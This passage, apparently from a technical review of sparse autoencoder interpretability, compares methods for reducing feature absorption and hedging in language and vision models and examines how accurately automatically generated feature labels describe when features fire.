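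Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features in five nested groups, the smallest of which had 2,048. They compared it with BatchTopK, a version of Top-k that fixes the average number of active features per token but lets the number vary between tokens. At an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one feature per first letter, and BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 72 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept a feature for female words that fires on "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a feature for each name.

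Changing the number of groups involves a tradeoff between reducing absorption and improving reconstruction. With three groups, absorption was worse and reconstruction better than with five. With ten, absorption was slightly better than with five, but reconstruction and the automatic score for feature descriptions were considerably worse.

### Hedging between two concepts

The smallest group in a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs have a different fault. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that a single feature mixes two correlated concepts when the SAE has too few features to give each its own, which they call hedging.

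The numbers from the toy example show why mixing pays. The input is w₁ with probability 0.20 and w₁ + w₂ with probability 0.05, but this time there is only one feature. Let its direction be cos θ · w₁ + sin θ · w₂, and use the same direction for reading and writing. The average squared error is

0.30 − 0.20 cos² θ − 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)².

A pure "starts with S" feature has θ = 0 and an error of 0.05. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when θ is about 13 degrees and the feature contains 0.24 times as much of w₂ as of w₁. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE on data with these probabilities and got a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixed feature fires on exactly the same inputs as the pure one.

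The label "starts with S" therefore still describes when this feature fires, but it omits that the feature adds a little of "short" to the reconstruction of all other S words. The problem is worse when neither concept implies the other. If the two tend to occur together, the mixed feature also fires on inputs that contain only the second concept, so its label is too narrow. If they tend to occur apart, the feature subtracts some of the second concept and responds more weakly when both are present.

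To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then added 64 new features and continued training. If an old feature's decoder direction had included part of a missing feature, it should change along the new features' directions. This change was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, and it exceeded the level expected from noise at every width. In one case, they added a single feature, which learned to fire on code that loads style sheets into web pages. The old feature whose decoder lost the most of the new feature's direction responds to "rel", an attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. Before the addition, the label "rel attribute" would have described the old feature's inputs well enough, but not everything its decoder added to the SAE's reconstruction.

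Absorption subtracts a specific concept from what the general feature responds to, and hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel by giving each nested reconstruction its own weight in the loss. In a toy example with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner reconstruction gave nearly perfect features. When the specific concepts had probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best compromise, the general feature still included some of the most common concept and partly skipped the rarest. In a language model, a "female names" feature could therefore respond too strongly or too weakly to a name depending on how often the name appears in the training text.

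On Gemma-2-2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than equal weights or a plain SAE, both on feature splitting and on tests of how well one feature identifies a concept. Higher weights did better on one of the two tests based on ablation, and Chanin and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

### Features that need a parent

Muchane and colleagues build the formula for "corgi" into the SAE. Their hierarchical SAE has a top level of ordinary features, each with its own small SAE of 16 or 64 specific features. The small SAE runs only when its parent is active, and at most one of its features contributes. The reconstruction adds the parent's vector to that of the chosen child, as in "dog" plus "corgi | dog". The loss also includes a term, with a weight of 0.1, for how well the top level alone reconstructs the input.

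They trained it on layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B using Wikipedia text in many languages. Compared with a Top-k SAE, it had less absorption on the first-letter test, and absorption grew more slowly as the SAEs got wider. Reconstruction was no worse, and the version with 64 children per parent matched a plain SAE that needs four times as much computation. It also had fewer duplicate features for different languages. An English sentence and its French translation shared about 3.8 of their eight most active features on average, against 3.1 for the plain SAE.

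*Tree SAE* extends the idea to several levels. Each feature has an assigned parent and can fire only if the parent does, and the loss trains each level to reconstruct the input together with the levels above it. During training, the method periodically moves features that have stopped firing to parents with more error left to explain. On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features, Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than Top-k SAEs at every sparsity tested, and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. They reconstructed the activations better than either, but more of their features never fired.

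Letting a child feature fire only when its parent is active rules out one form of absorption, in which the child fires without the parent. But the rule doesn't make the parent fire. If "female words" is inactive on "Lily", the gate also turns off the "Lily" feature, and only the reconstruction loss pushes the parent to respond. A feature assigned to a different parent can still fire in place of "female words".

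A gate does not make the parent's label true of its children either. In one Tree SAE, feature 1343 fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". One of its children fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", and always together with the parent, which is weakly active on those words. In another Tree SAE, a feature that fires on about 20 per cent of all tokens, with no evident theme, counts as the parent of many unrelated features. *Tree SAE* therefore adds a second condition. A linear probe finds the direction that best detects the inputs on which the child fires, and the decoder directions of both parent and child must be closely aligned with it. Tree SAEs contained many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than Top-k or Matryoshka SAEs did, though some of the pairs assigned in Tree SAEs did not meet both.

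Two features that pass this stricter test share a direction, but one may still not be a kind of the other. For example, Muchane and colleagues describe a parent labelled "marriage" with a child for divorce, and one for the Bay Area with a child for Stanford. When they trained their SAE on Gemma's unembeddings, the word "Chicago" activated a parent they describe as US states, through a child for Midwestern states. Chicago is a city, so a reader who took "US states" literally would not have predicted this. "Places in the US" might be a better label, but someone would need to test it on rivers and national parks.

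### A penalty for overlapping features

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, leave the SAE's structure alone and add a term to the loss. For each feature i, they find the feature j whose decoder direction is most similar. They then add

ρ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖),

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of feature i's summed squared activations over a whole batch of inputs.

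In the toy example, this reverses which arrangement has the lower penalty. Take a batch with 20 other S words and 5 copies of "short". With separate features, the two norms are √25 and √5, which add up to 7.24. With absorption, they are √20 and √10, or 7.63 in total. The ordinary sparsity penalty is lower for absorption because it adds up activations one input at a time. The norms alone would still favor partial absorption, since their sum falls to 7.07 when "short" absorbs a third of the S direction. The factor ρ² fixes this because it is zero when the features are at right angles, so separate features have no penalty. If the model's own concepts aren't quite at right angles, as Nava and Wyart argue, the penalty will push the features slightly away from them.

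Jin and colleagues compared the designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 features with about 100 active per token. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalizes similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the features fire. The figures are averages over five training runs. Output similarity is 1 if the model's predictions don't change when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. The description score is how accurately a language model predicts whether a feature fires on new excerpts, given the feature's description.

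| SAE | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Output similarity | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.9621 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.9597 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.9615 | 0.930 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.9628 | 0.931 |

C2R removes about two thirds of the absorption without measurably worsening reconstruction. Jin and colleagues say it had the least absorption in these runs, but Matryoshka's rate is lower in their own figures, both here and on Llama-3-8B (0.035 for Matryoshka, 0.041 for C2R and 0.147 for BatchTopK). C2R had the lowest rate on Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK was below 0.01. The differences in splitting are within the margin of error. The BatchTopK rate of 0.19 is far from the 0.49 that Bussmann and colleagues measured on the same layer with sparser SAEs and different training text, so comparisons between designs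 are only safe within one study.

### Whether the repaired labels predict more

The first-letter results showed that a low absorption rate doesn't guarantee an accurate label, and one of Jin and colleagues' control experiments shows that it doesn't guarantee a better SAE either. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of features instead of nearest neighbors, absorption fell to 0.026, less than half the rate of the full method. But output similarity dropped from 0.963 to 0.944, and the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbor rose from 0.10 to 0.57.

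The description scores are closer to a test of labels, since they use excerpts that the describer hasn't seen. They are practically identical for all four designs, even though the absorption rate differs by a factor of five, so they aren't evidence that the repaired labels predict more. The repairs could still be useful. A random excerpt that doesn't activate a "female names" feature will rarely contain a female name, so the test would seldom detect a gap at "Lily".

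Better evidence comes from tasks in which a single feature has to identify a concept. Bussmann and colleagues used 35 of these tasks, covering professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every sparsity, so the improvement isn't confined to first letters. Matryoshka SAEs also did better in ablation tests. One of these tests removes the features for one class and checks whether a probe for that class fails while probes for other classes keep working. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the score was 0.037 for Matryoshka, 0.023 for C2R and 0.005 for BatchTopK. These results suggest that the new SAEs contain features that fit general concepts better. However, the researchers found those features by using examples with known answers, which someone relying on a label doesn't have.

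Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka SAEs on models that play chess and Othello, where the state of the board provides a known set of concepts. The SAEs matched those concepts no better than other designs did, and somewhat worse when many features were active. The researchers suggest that the chess model's small size may explain the worse matches. Board positions may also have too little hierarchy for the method to help.

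A repaired label may not carry over to another SAE either. Martin-Linares and Ling note that Matryoshka features still vary between training runs. They repeatedly retrained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, each time keeping the features that contributed most to the model's predictions and freezing their encoder directions. After seven rounds, 197 of about 65,000 features had survived the last two selections. That number depends on their selection rule, so it is little evidence of how many features are stable in general. But labels for features kept this way would at least refer to the same encoder directions in every SAE that reuses them.

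The "female words" feature would be a good subject for a direct test. Bussmann and colleagues support their account of it with example texts, where the Matryoshka version fires on "Lily" and "Sue". Someone could write the label from half of the female names in the stories, then measure how often the feature fires on the other half, separately for names that have their own feature and names that don't. If Matryoshka training has kept the general feature whole, the two rates should be about equal. Measuring how often the feature fires on boys' names and words such as "dress" would then show whether it had gained those female names only by becoming too broad.

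## General and specific concepts in vision models

A vision model could have one unit each for tennis rackets, tennis courts and tennis players, but no unit for tennis. "Tennis" would then be only a researcher's name for the three together. If one unit fires on rackets, courts and players alike, the general label describes something in the model. Photographs are convenient for checking this because lexicographers and biologists have already sorted thousands of visible things into hierarchies of general and specific groups.

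### Whales and warships

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAE features with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The class names come from WordNet, so each class belongs to broader groups in WordNet's hierarchy. They studied DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. For each of its 40 layers, they trained an SAE with 12,288 features using only the class token, a single vector that collects information about the whole image.

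For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group containing all of them. They then computed

coverage = (number of classes on the list) / (number of classes in the group).

By definition, the group contains every class on the list, so class-level precision is always 1, and coverage is the recall of the group's name as a label. A feature that fires on a single class has a coverage of 1 without being general, so Olson and colleagues also measured height, the average number of steps from the listed classes up to the group.

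In layer 24, most features fired either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. Feature 657 was an exception, but it fired on only seven of ImageNet's 59 kinds of bird, a coverage of 0.119. By layer 36, 90 features had full coverage of a group with more than one class, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. The paper's results show that later layers fit the tree better, although its discussion states that early layers do. The trend may partly reflect how the class token works, since a linear probe couldn't classify images from that token in the early layers.

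*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, compared SAE features with random vectors and the model's original dimensions. Over all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the 61,440 original dimensions. SAE features therefore match WordNet groups more often than chance would produce, but only about one in a thousand do.

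Full coverage is weaker evidence when the group is small. ImageNet has only two classes of whale, the grey whale and the killer whale, so its images can't distinguish a feature for "whale" from one for "grey whale OR killer whale", though photographs of humpbacks could. A single exception can also lower coverage sharply. If a feature fired on all 59 kinds of bird and on airliners, the smallest group containing them would include most of ImageNet, and coverage would fall from 1 to below 0.1, even though "bird, and also airliners" would still describe the feature well.

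### Placing features in the tree of species

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used the biological classification of species instead. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on representations of photographs of living things from the iNaturalist collection. In this kind of SAE, the first features have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. They chose the sizes of the SAE's five groups of features to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families.

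A feature's depth in the tree is an average over all pairs of the 16 images that activate it most strongly. Each pair contributes the depth of the most specific group that contains both species, where depth 1 is a kingdom, 2 a phylum, 3 a class and 4 an order. The monosemanticity score in the table measures how similar a feature's images are to one another.

| Matryoshka level | Features added | Average depth | Average monosemanticity score |
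|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| Second | 13 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| Third | 53 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 290 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | 1,177 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that the SAE's order can be aligned with the human one. The order holds only roughly, because the first level has a greater average depth than the second, and the third and fourth are nearly equal. The first level has only three features, so its average could easily be off. But from the second level to the fifth, the average depth increases by only 1.14, although the biological tree descends three ranks over those levels.

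These depths are also hard to interpret. Many pairs of plants share a class or an order, so a feature that fired equally on all plants would score well above 1. Pach and colleagues don't report the average depth for random pairs of images. The 16 images that activate a feature most strongly may also be more alike than the other images that activate it, which would make a general feature look specific.

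An average can also hide a mixture. Suppose eight of a feature's images show one species of oak and eight show one species of owl. Of the 120 pairs, 56 show the same species, at depth 7, and 64 share only the root of the taxonomic tree, at depth 0. The average is 56 × 7/120 = 3.27, which suggests a feature for a biological class, although the feature fires on just these two species.

### What a feature for tennis should do

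ImageNet and iNaturalist arrange things by kind. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) use a broader relation between parent and child concepts. A child can be a kind of its parent, as tennis is a kind of sport, or a specific aspect of it, as a tennis racket is an aspect of tennis. They set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of such concepts, using tennis as the running example.

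Three requirements concern meaning. Each feature should correspond to a concept people can understand, each child should be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent should be related to one another, as rackets and serves are. The other four concern how the features fire on individual images. Let t be the activation of "tennis", r the activation of "tennis racket", and m the largest activation among all the children of "tennis", which might also include "tennis serve" and "tennis court". The measures are then

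- activation implication = P(t > 0, given r > 0),
- activation dominance = P(t ≥ r, given t > 0 and r > 0),
- refinement frequency = P(m > 0, given t > 0), and
- conditional correlation = ρ(t, m) over the images with m > 0,

where P is the share of images and ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two quantities and runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose "tennis racket" fires on 100 photographs. If "tennis" fires on 95 of them, activation implication is 0.95. If "tennis" is at least as strong as "tennis racket" on 57 of those 95, activation dominance is 0.60. If "tennis" fires on 400 photographs in total, and at least one of its children also fires on 240 of them, refinement frequency is 0.60.

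Of the four measures, activation implication comes closest to testing the label, because a reader who sees "tennis" expects the feature to fire on rackets. Grandien and colleagues don't require the other measures to be perfect. A model can detect a racket with high confidence but have low confidence about whether it is for tennis or squash, so the child feature may reasonably be stronger than the parent on some images. And "tennis" may fire alone on a picture of a scoreboard if the SAE has no feature for scoreboards.

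### Hard and soft absorption

Activation implication detects the kind of absorption in which the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short", which Grandien and colleagues call hard absorption. They also describe soft absorption, a gradual version illustrated with five photographs, in which both features fire but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

| Photograph | "Tennis racket" | "Tennis" |
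|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

"Tennis" fires on all five and is always stronger than "tennis racket", so activation implication and dominance are both perfect. Only the conditional correlation, which is −1 if "tennis racket" is the only active child, reveals the problem.

The toy SAE for "starts with S" shows how one encoder can produce both soft and hard absorption. The encoder direction of its general feature is w₁ − w₂. On an input w₁ + b·w₂, where b is the strength of the specific concept, the general feature's activation is 1 − b if b is below 1 (soft absorption) and zero otherwise (hard absorption). The reconstruction stays exact up to b = 1 because the specific feature supplies the missing part of w₁. A penalty on total activation favors this weakening at every strength. A Top-k SAE limits only the number of active features, so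 weakening the general feature has no benefit until its activation reaches zero. Soft absorption in a Top-k SAE may therefore be a by-product of hard absorption.

Soft absorption could affect how the feature gets its label. A person or model looking at the strongest examples would see tennis pictures without a prominent racket, and might write "tennis court". "Tennis" can still be true as a description of when the feature fires, provided that any activation above zero counts as firing.

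A negative correlation can also arise without absorption. A close-up of a racket gives strong evidence of a racket but weaker evidence of tennis than a picture of a whole match does, so even a feature that tracked tennis perfectly would weaken as the racket filled the frame. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether the "tennis racket" feature writes part of the "tennis" direction, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

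### How six designs performed

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,144 features, on image representations from DINOv2, Google's Gemma 4 E2B, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Two of the SAEs were Matryoshka designs. Bussmann and colleagues' version nests groups of features, while the other nests sparsity levels by reconstructing each image several times with different numbers of active features, from 64 up to all 6,144. The remaining four were an ordinary Top-k SAE, Muchane and colleagues' hierarchical SAE, EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to different groups, and MP-SAE, which picks features one at a time to account for what the previous ones left over.

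Only the hierarchical SAE has parent and child features built in. For the other SAEs, the researchers ran 500,000 captioned web images through each one and made one feature the parent of another if it was active for at least 90 per cent of the child's firing, weighted by the child's activation. They removed small isolated groups and any parent whose children made up 5 per cent or more of all features, since such parents tend to be active all the time without a clear meaning. They computed the measures on a separate set of 500,000 images.

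The CLIP results below are averages over three training runs. Sibling overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of the sets of images on which two children of the same parent fire.

| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Children per parent | Sibling overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 2,120 | 225 | 13.4 | 0.02 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 15.8 | 0.01 |
| Matryoshka, nested groups | 1,012 | 99 | 17.0 | 0.02 |
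| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| Hierarchical SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 16.0 | 0.00 |

MP-SAE is missing because no pair of its features met the 90 per cent rule often enough to form a hierarchy.

The Top-k SAE did well on the measures of meaning, even though it wasn't trained to form a hierarchy. Children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But the SAE's activations fit the hierarchy poorly, with low dominance and correlation, and parents rarely fired with any of their children. EWG-SAE was no better and often slightly worse.

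Both Matryoshka designs did better on the activation measures overall. With nested groups, however, children were no more specific relative to their parents than expected by chance. Grandien and colleagues suggest that this design reduces absorption but mostly learns abstract features. Nested sparsity gave the best combination, with parents that often fired with their children and a hierarchy of five or six levels. The clearest step from general to specific was between the top two levels, and the most general features were the least likely to have an active child.

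In the hierarchical SAE, parents and children consistently fired together because the design requires it. But the strengths of their activations were poorly correlated, and hardly any child was more specific than its parent. Most of the children were incoherent. One parent responds to kitchens and living rooms, but its children have no clear connection to it, and the images that most strongly activate one of them share no evident concept. Muchane and colleagues developed the design on a language model, so it may suit text better or need different settings for images.

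The average conditional correlation was positive for every design, but each design had many parents with a negative one. The rankings were similar on the other two models, which suggests that the weaknesses come from the SAEs rather than the representations they take as input.

The researchers built the later hierarchies only from pairs that already had high activation implication, so high implication in those hierarchies is not a finding. If "tennis" did not fire on half of all rackets, the two features would never become parent and child, and the measures would miss the absorption. When the researchers paired features by a different similarity measure, implication was much lower. With MP-SAE, parents then fired on only 12 per cent of the images that activated their children. Activation dominance was still 0.94 because it counts only images on which both fire, so each of these measures means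 little without the others.

### General, or merely mixed?

To test whether "tennis" is more general than "tennis racket", Grandien and colleagues compare the monosemanticity scores that Pach and colleagues introduced. If aᵢ is a feature's activation on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between a model's representations of images i and j, the score is

Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ,

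where both sums run over pairs of images. It is an average similarity in which the pairs that activate the feature most strongly count most. A parent-child pair gets an abstractness score of 1 if the parent's monosemanticity score is lower than the child's, and 0 if not. The idea is that pictures of tennis in general differ more from one another than pictures of rackets do.

Pictures that share only a general concept are less alike than pictures of the same subject, but so are pictures that have nothing in common. As an invented example, suppose that two pictures of the same subject have a similarity of 0.80, two pictures of different tennis subjects 0.60, and two unrelated pictures 0.46. If a "tennis" feature fires equally on rackets, serves, courts and trophies, a quarter of its pairs will show the same subject, so its score, the average similarity of its pairs, is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 ×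 0.60 = 0.65. A feature that fires equally on rackets and teapots scores 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.63. Both scores are below the 0.80 of "tennis racket", so both features count as suitable parents for it, and the racket-and-teapot feature counts as slightly more abstract than "tennis". The score alone therefore can't distinguish an abstraction from a mixed collection.

The way the hierarchy is built makes the problem worse. A parent has to fire on nearly all of a child's images. If it also fires on other images, its average similarity will usually drop, whatever those images show.

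Pach and colleagues checked the monosemanticity score against human judgements. In 1,000 comparisons, they showed participants the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score 56 per cent of the time when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and more than 90 per cent when they differed by over 0.5. This supports the score as a measure of focus, but it doesn't show whether an unfocused unit is general or mixed, because the researchers didn't ask participants about that.

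Grandien and colleagues tested the abstractness score on ImageNet's hierarchy, treating each class or group as a perfect feature. The parent scored lower than the child in 94 per cent of parent-child pairs. The test did not include a control in which ImageNet's classes were grouped at random, and those invented parents would presumably also score lower than their children.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) computed average monosemanticity scores for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations, and the averages were hard to tell apart. They acknowledge that the score was designed for single features, not averages over an SAE. This result is a reason to put less trust in average scores for whole SAE designs, but it doesn't refute the abstractness score, because that score compares features in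 pairs.

#### What the other measures add

Sibling similarity is the most direct safeguard. Grandien and colleagues average the representations of each child's 20 strongest images, then measure how similar these averages are among the children of one parent. If a parent's children were "racket" and "teapot", their similarity would be low, which would show that the parent is a mixture of unrelated concepts.

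Sibling similarity is an incomplete safeguard because it doesn't cover images on which the parent fires without any child. In the Top-k SAE, the low refinement frequency indicates that such images were the majority for many parents. A "tennis" feature with closely related children could also fire on teapots, and sibling similarity wouldn't change unless one of the children was a teapot feature. A high refinement frequency means there are fewer such images, so the two measures are more informative together.

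The other gap concerns incoherent child features. If a feature fires on all kinds of images, their average is close to the average of the whole collection, so two such features will look alike. In the hierarchical SAE, two features chosen at random had a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.61 in the Top-k SAE. Grandien and colleagues therefore compare siblings in each design with random pairs from the same design. In the hierarchical SAE, siblings were barely more similar than random pairs.

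Near-duplicate features also raise sibling similarity. In the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, about 1,700 features on CLIP shared more than half of their firing with a sibling. Some of that SAE's depth may therefore come from features that should have the same label rather than from finer distinctions.

Grandien and colleagues warn that the measures build on one another, and that comparing parents with children makes sense only if the features are interpretable. But they assess interpretability with the monosemanticity score, which they also use to judge whether a feature is a good parent. They treat a low score as a sign that a feature is incoherent, but also as a sign that it is a good parent. They refer readers to other work for proper tests of interpretability and recommend human inspection alongside the numbers.

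*DUNE* (2026), a study of ways to separate mixed neurons, includes judgments of whether a grid of nine images shares "a single, nameable concept". A grid of tennis images would pass this test and a grid of rackets and teapots would fail, even if their similarity scores were equal. Some cases would still be a matter of choice. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that a neuron for airplanes and airports can be described as responding to two concepts or to one, aviation.

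Klotz and colleagues tested features by editing photographs. They made 2,534 pairs of pictures that differ in a single type of object, by removing it with an image generator and checking the result by hand. They then measured whether the features matched to that object stopped firing. This measure fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, so it passes the check that the monosemanticity score failed. The photographs come from COCO, which includes "tennis racket" among its object types. Removing the racket from a picture of a match should stop a "tennis racket" feature from firing, while a real "tennis" feature should keep firing because of the court and the player. A feature for rackets and teapots should also stop firing.

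#### Birds, angels and pools

Grandien and colleagues show both successes and failures among the hierarchies from the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity. In one hierarchy, a general feature for birds covers several types of bird, including chickens, which divide further into roosters, hens and eggs. It also covers angels, probably because of their wings. "Bird" is a good label for this general feature except for the surprising inclusion of angels, and "winged creature" might cover everything except the eggs. Testing the feature on pictures of bats and butterflies would help to decide between the two labels.

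An automatic naming method labelled another parent "asheville", although it responds mainly to birds flying against an open sky. Its children include features that respond to pictures of the moon and of plants, which have little connection to the parent or to each other. A third parent, labelled "moroccan", has children that are mostly noise, and one of them fires on placeholder graphics. In these cases, a short label makes features that merely tend to fire together look like a single concept.

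The parent labelled "pool" is the hardest to classify. Its children respond to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions, which use the same word for very different sights. The label fails as a description of what the pictures show, since a reader who took it to mean water would not expect billiards. It may still be an abstraction of what people write in captions, in which case rock pools should activate the feature too. The similarity scores can't show whether it is one, because they depend on the model that compares the images. CLIP places billiards near swimming pools, but DINOv2, which was trained without captions, would probably be much less likely to.

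## Labels that are too broad and the Dart feature called web development

Some units respond to one simple thing, but the labeller names a much broader category. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports two such cases and describes a labeller trained to avoid the problem.

Feature 1943 comes from a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their labels and strongest examples, labeled it "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A language model wrote a text to fit this label, about putting a button inside an HTML template, but the feature's activation on that text was zero. The new label names the Dart programming language, its core library, a file from Flutter (a toolkit for building apps in Dart) and the terms "Zone", "async" and "Future". A text written to fit the new label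 gave an activation of 135.54.

Feature 31936 comes from an SAE on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 labelled it as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". A sentence about an analyst who checks figures, signs a report and sends it off contains three such verbs, but it didn't activate the feature. He and colleagues got an activation of 12.44 from a text written from a different label, about films with "Hates" in the title. The text listed invented titles such as "She Hates Paris".

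Dart is a programming language and "hates" is a third-person verb, so people who checked the broad labels against the strongest examples would probably accept them. Measured against such a label, a feature has high precision but very low recall, as with "animal" for a neuron that fires on pets. In the Dart case, a narrower ordinary concept, "Dart code", may be enough to repair the label. It is also shorter than "web development", so the old label wasn't lossy because of its brevity.

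These texts don't show exactly which narrower concept is right. The Dart text contains every term in the new label, and "Zone" alone might have activated the feature. The other text has "Hates" in three titles, so we can't tell from it whether the titles matter. An ordinary sentence such as "she hates Mondays" would test that.

Near misses of this kind are more informative than a sentence about HTML. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used them to test a Qwen3-4B feature labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature fired on "can't" but had zero activation on "won't" and "don't". *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also found that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that sentences similar to the activating ones expose this better.

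### Why a labeller settles on a general category

A labeller usually sees only texts that activate the feature. If ten examples all show "can't", the labels "can't", "negative contractions" and "English words" all fit, and none of the examples rules out the two broader labels.

The examples can still favor the smallest category. Suppose that "can't" makes up a fifth of all negative contractions. If the feature responded to all of them equally, ten random examples would all be "can't" only about once in ten million times. But because the top ten are the strongest examples and not a random sample, a feature that responds to every negative contraction, and slightly more to "can't", could have the same top ten as one that responds only to "can't". Telling these two features apart requires weaker examples or a test on "won't".

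The instructions can also encourage general labels. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two standard prompts that Neuronpedia uses. One presents the five strongest examples, asks for a single sentence, and includes the instruction "Don't list examples of words" and sample answers for the labeller to imitate. In one sample, the only activating word is "arrest", from "cardiac arrest", and the answer is "words related to physical medical conditions". In another, words such as "disappearing" and "escaping" lead to "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'". GPT-5's label for the "Hates" feature is very similar to that answer. The sample may have suggested it, although He and colleagues don't say which prompt GPT-5 received.

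The labeller's ability matters too. *PRISM*'s developers first tried smaller language models and got poor or generic descriptions, as *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* notes.

### Training a labeller on activations

He and colleagues trained a labeller that takes a feature's decoder direction as input and uses no examples. The labeller is an instruction-tuned version of the model under study. They add the direction to its activations at a placeholder word in the prompt, just after the second layer. For Gemma 2 9B, they first trained the labeller to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels for 10,000 features, then improved it as follows.

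1. The labeller writes six candidate labels for each of 5,000 other features.
2. A second language model writes four short texts from each label.
3. The model under study processes the texts. The label's score is the feature's highest activation on any of the four.
4. The label with the highest score becomes the preferred one. The rejected one is usually the best of those that score at least 15 per cent lower.
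5. Training makes the labeller more likely to write the preferred label and less likely to write the rejected one.

They then repeated the process with candidates from the improved labeller. One feature's label changed from "HTML tags and their attributes" to the tag for a table footnote, and then to the tags for superscript text. Only texts generated from the last label activated the feature, so a narrower label isn't necessarily better.

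*SAEVerbalizer* also reads decoder directions, but it learns only from existing labels. Its largest version produced labels that agreed with the existing ones for 56 per cent of 1,000 held-out features. This shows that a direction contains much of the information in an example-based label, but matching a label that is too broad isn't a success. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B by He and colleagues, their labeller did worst on all three measures when they stopped training it after the first stage, in which it learned only from labels.

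Their main measure is generative accuracy. A language model writes ten new sentences from a label, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at more than half of the highest value stored on Neuronpedia. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over 300 features per layer that the labeller hadn't seen in training.

| Labeller | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 |
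|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21.03 | 27.77 | 33.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.00 | 49.43 | 55.67 |
| GPT-5 | 38.87 | 49.33 | 54.47 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.13 | 54.50 | 58.40 |

On layer 20, using Claude instead of the default labeller closes 19 points of the 25-point gap between the default labels and SAEExplainer's, so much of the problem seems to come from a weak labeller. But even with the best labels, more than half of the sentences on that layer fail.

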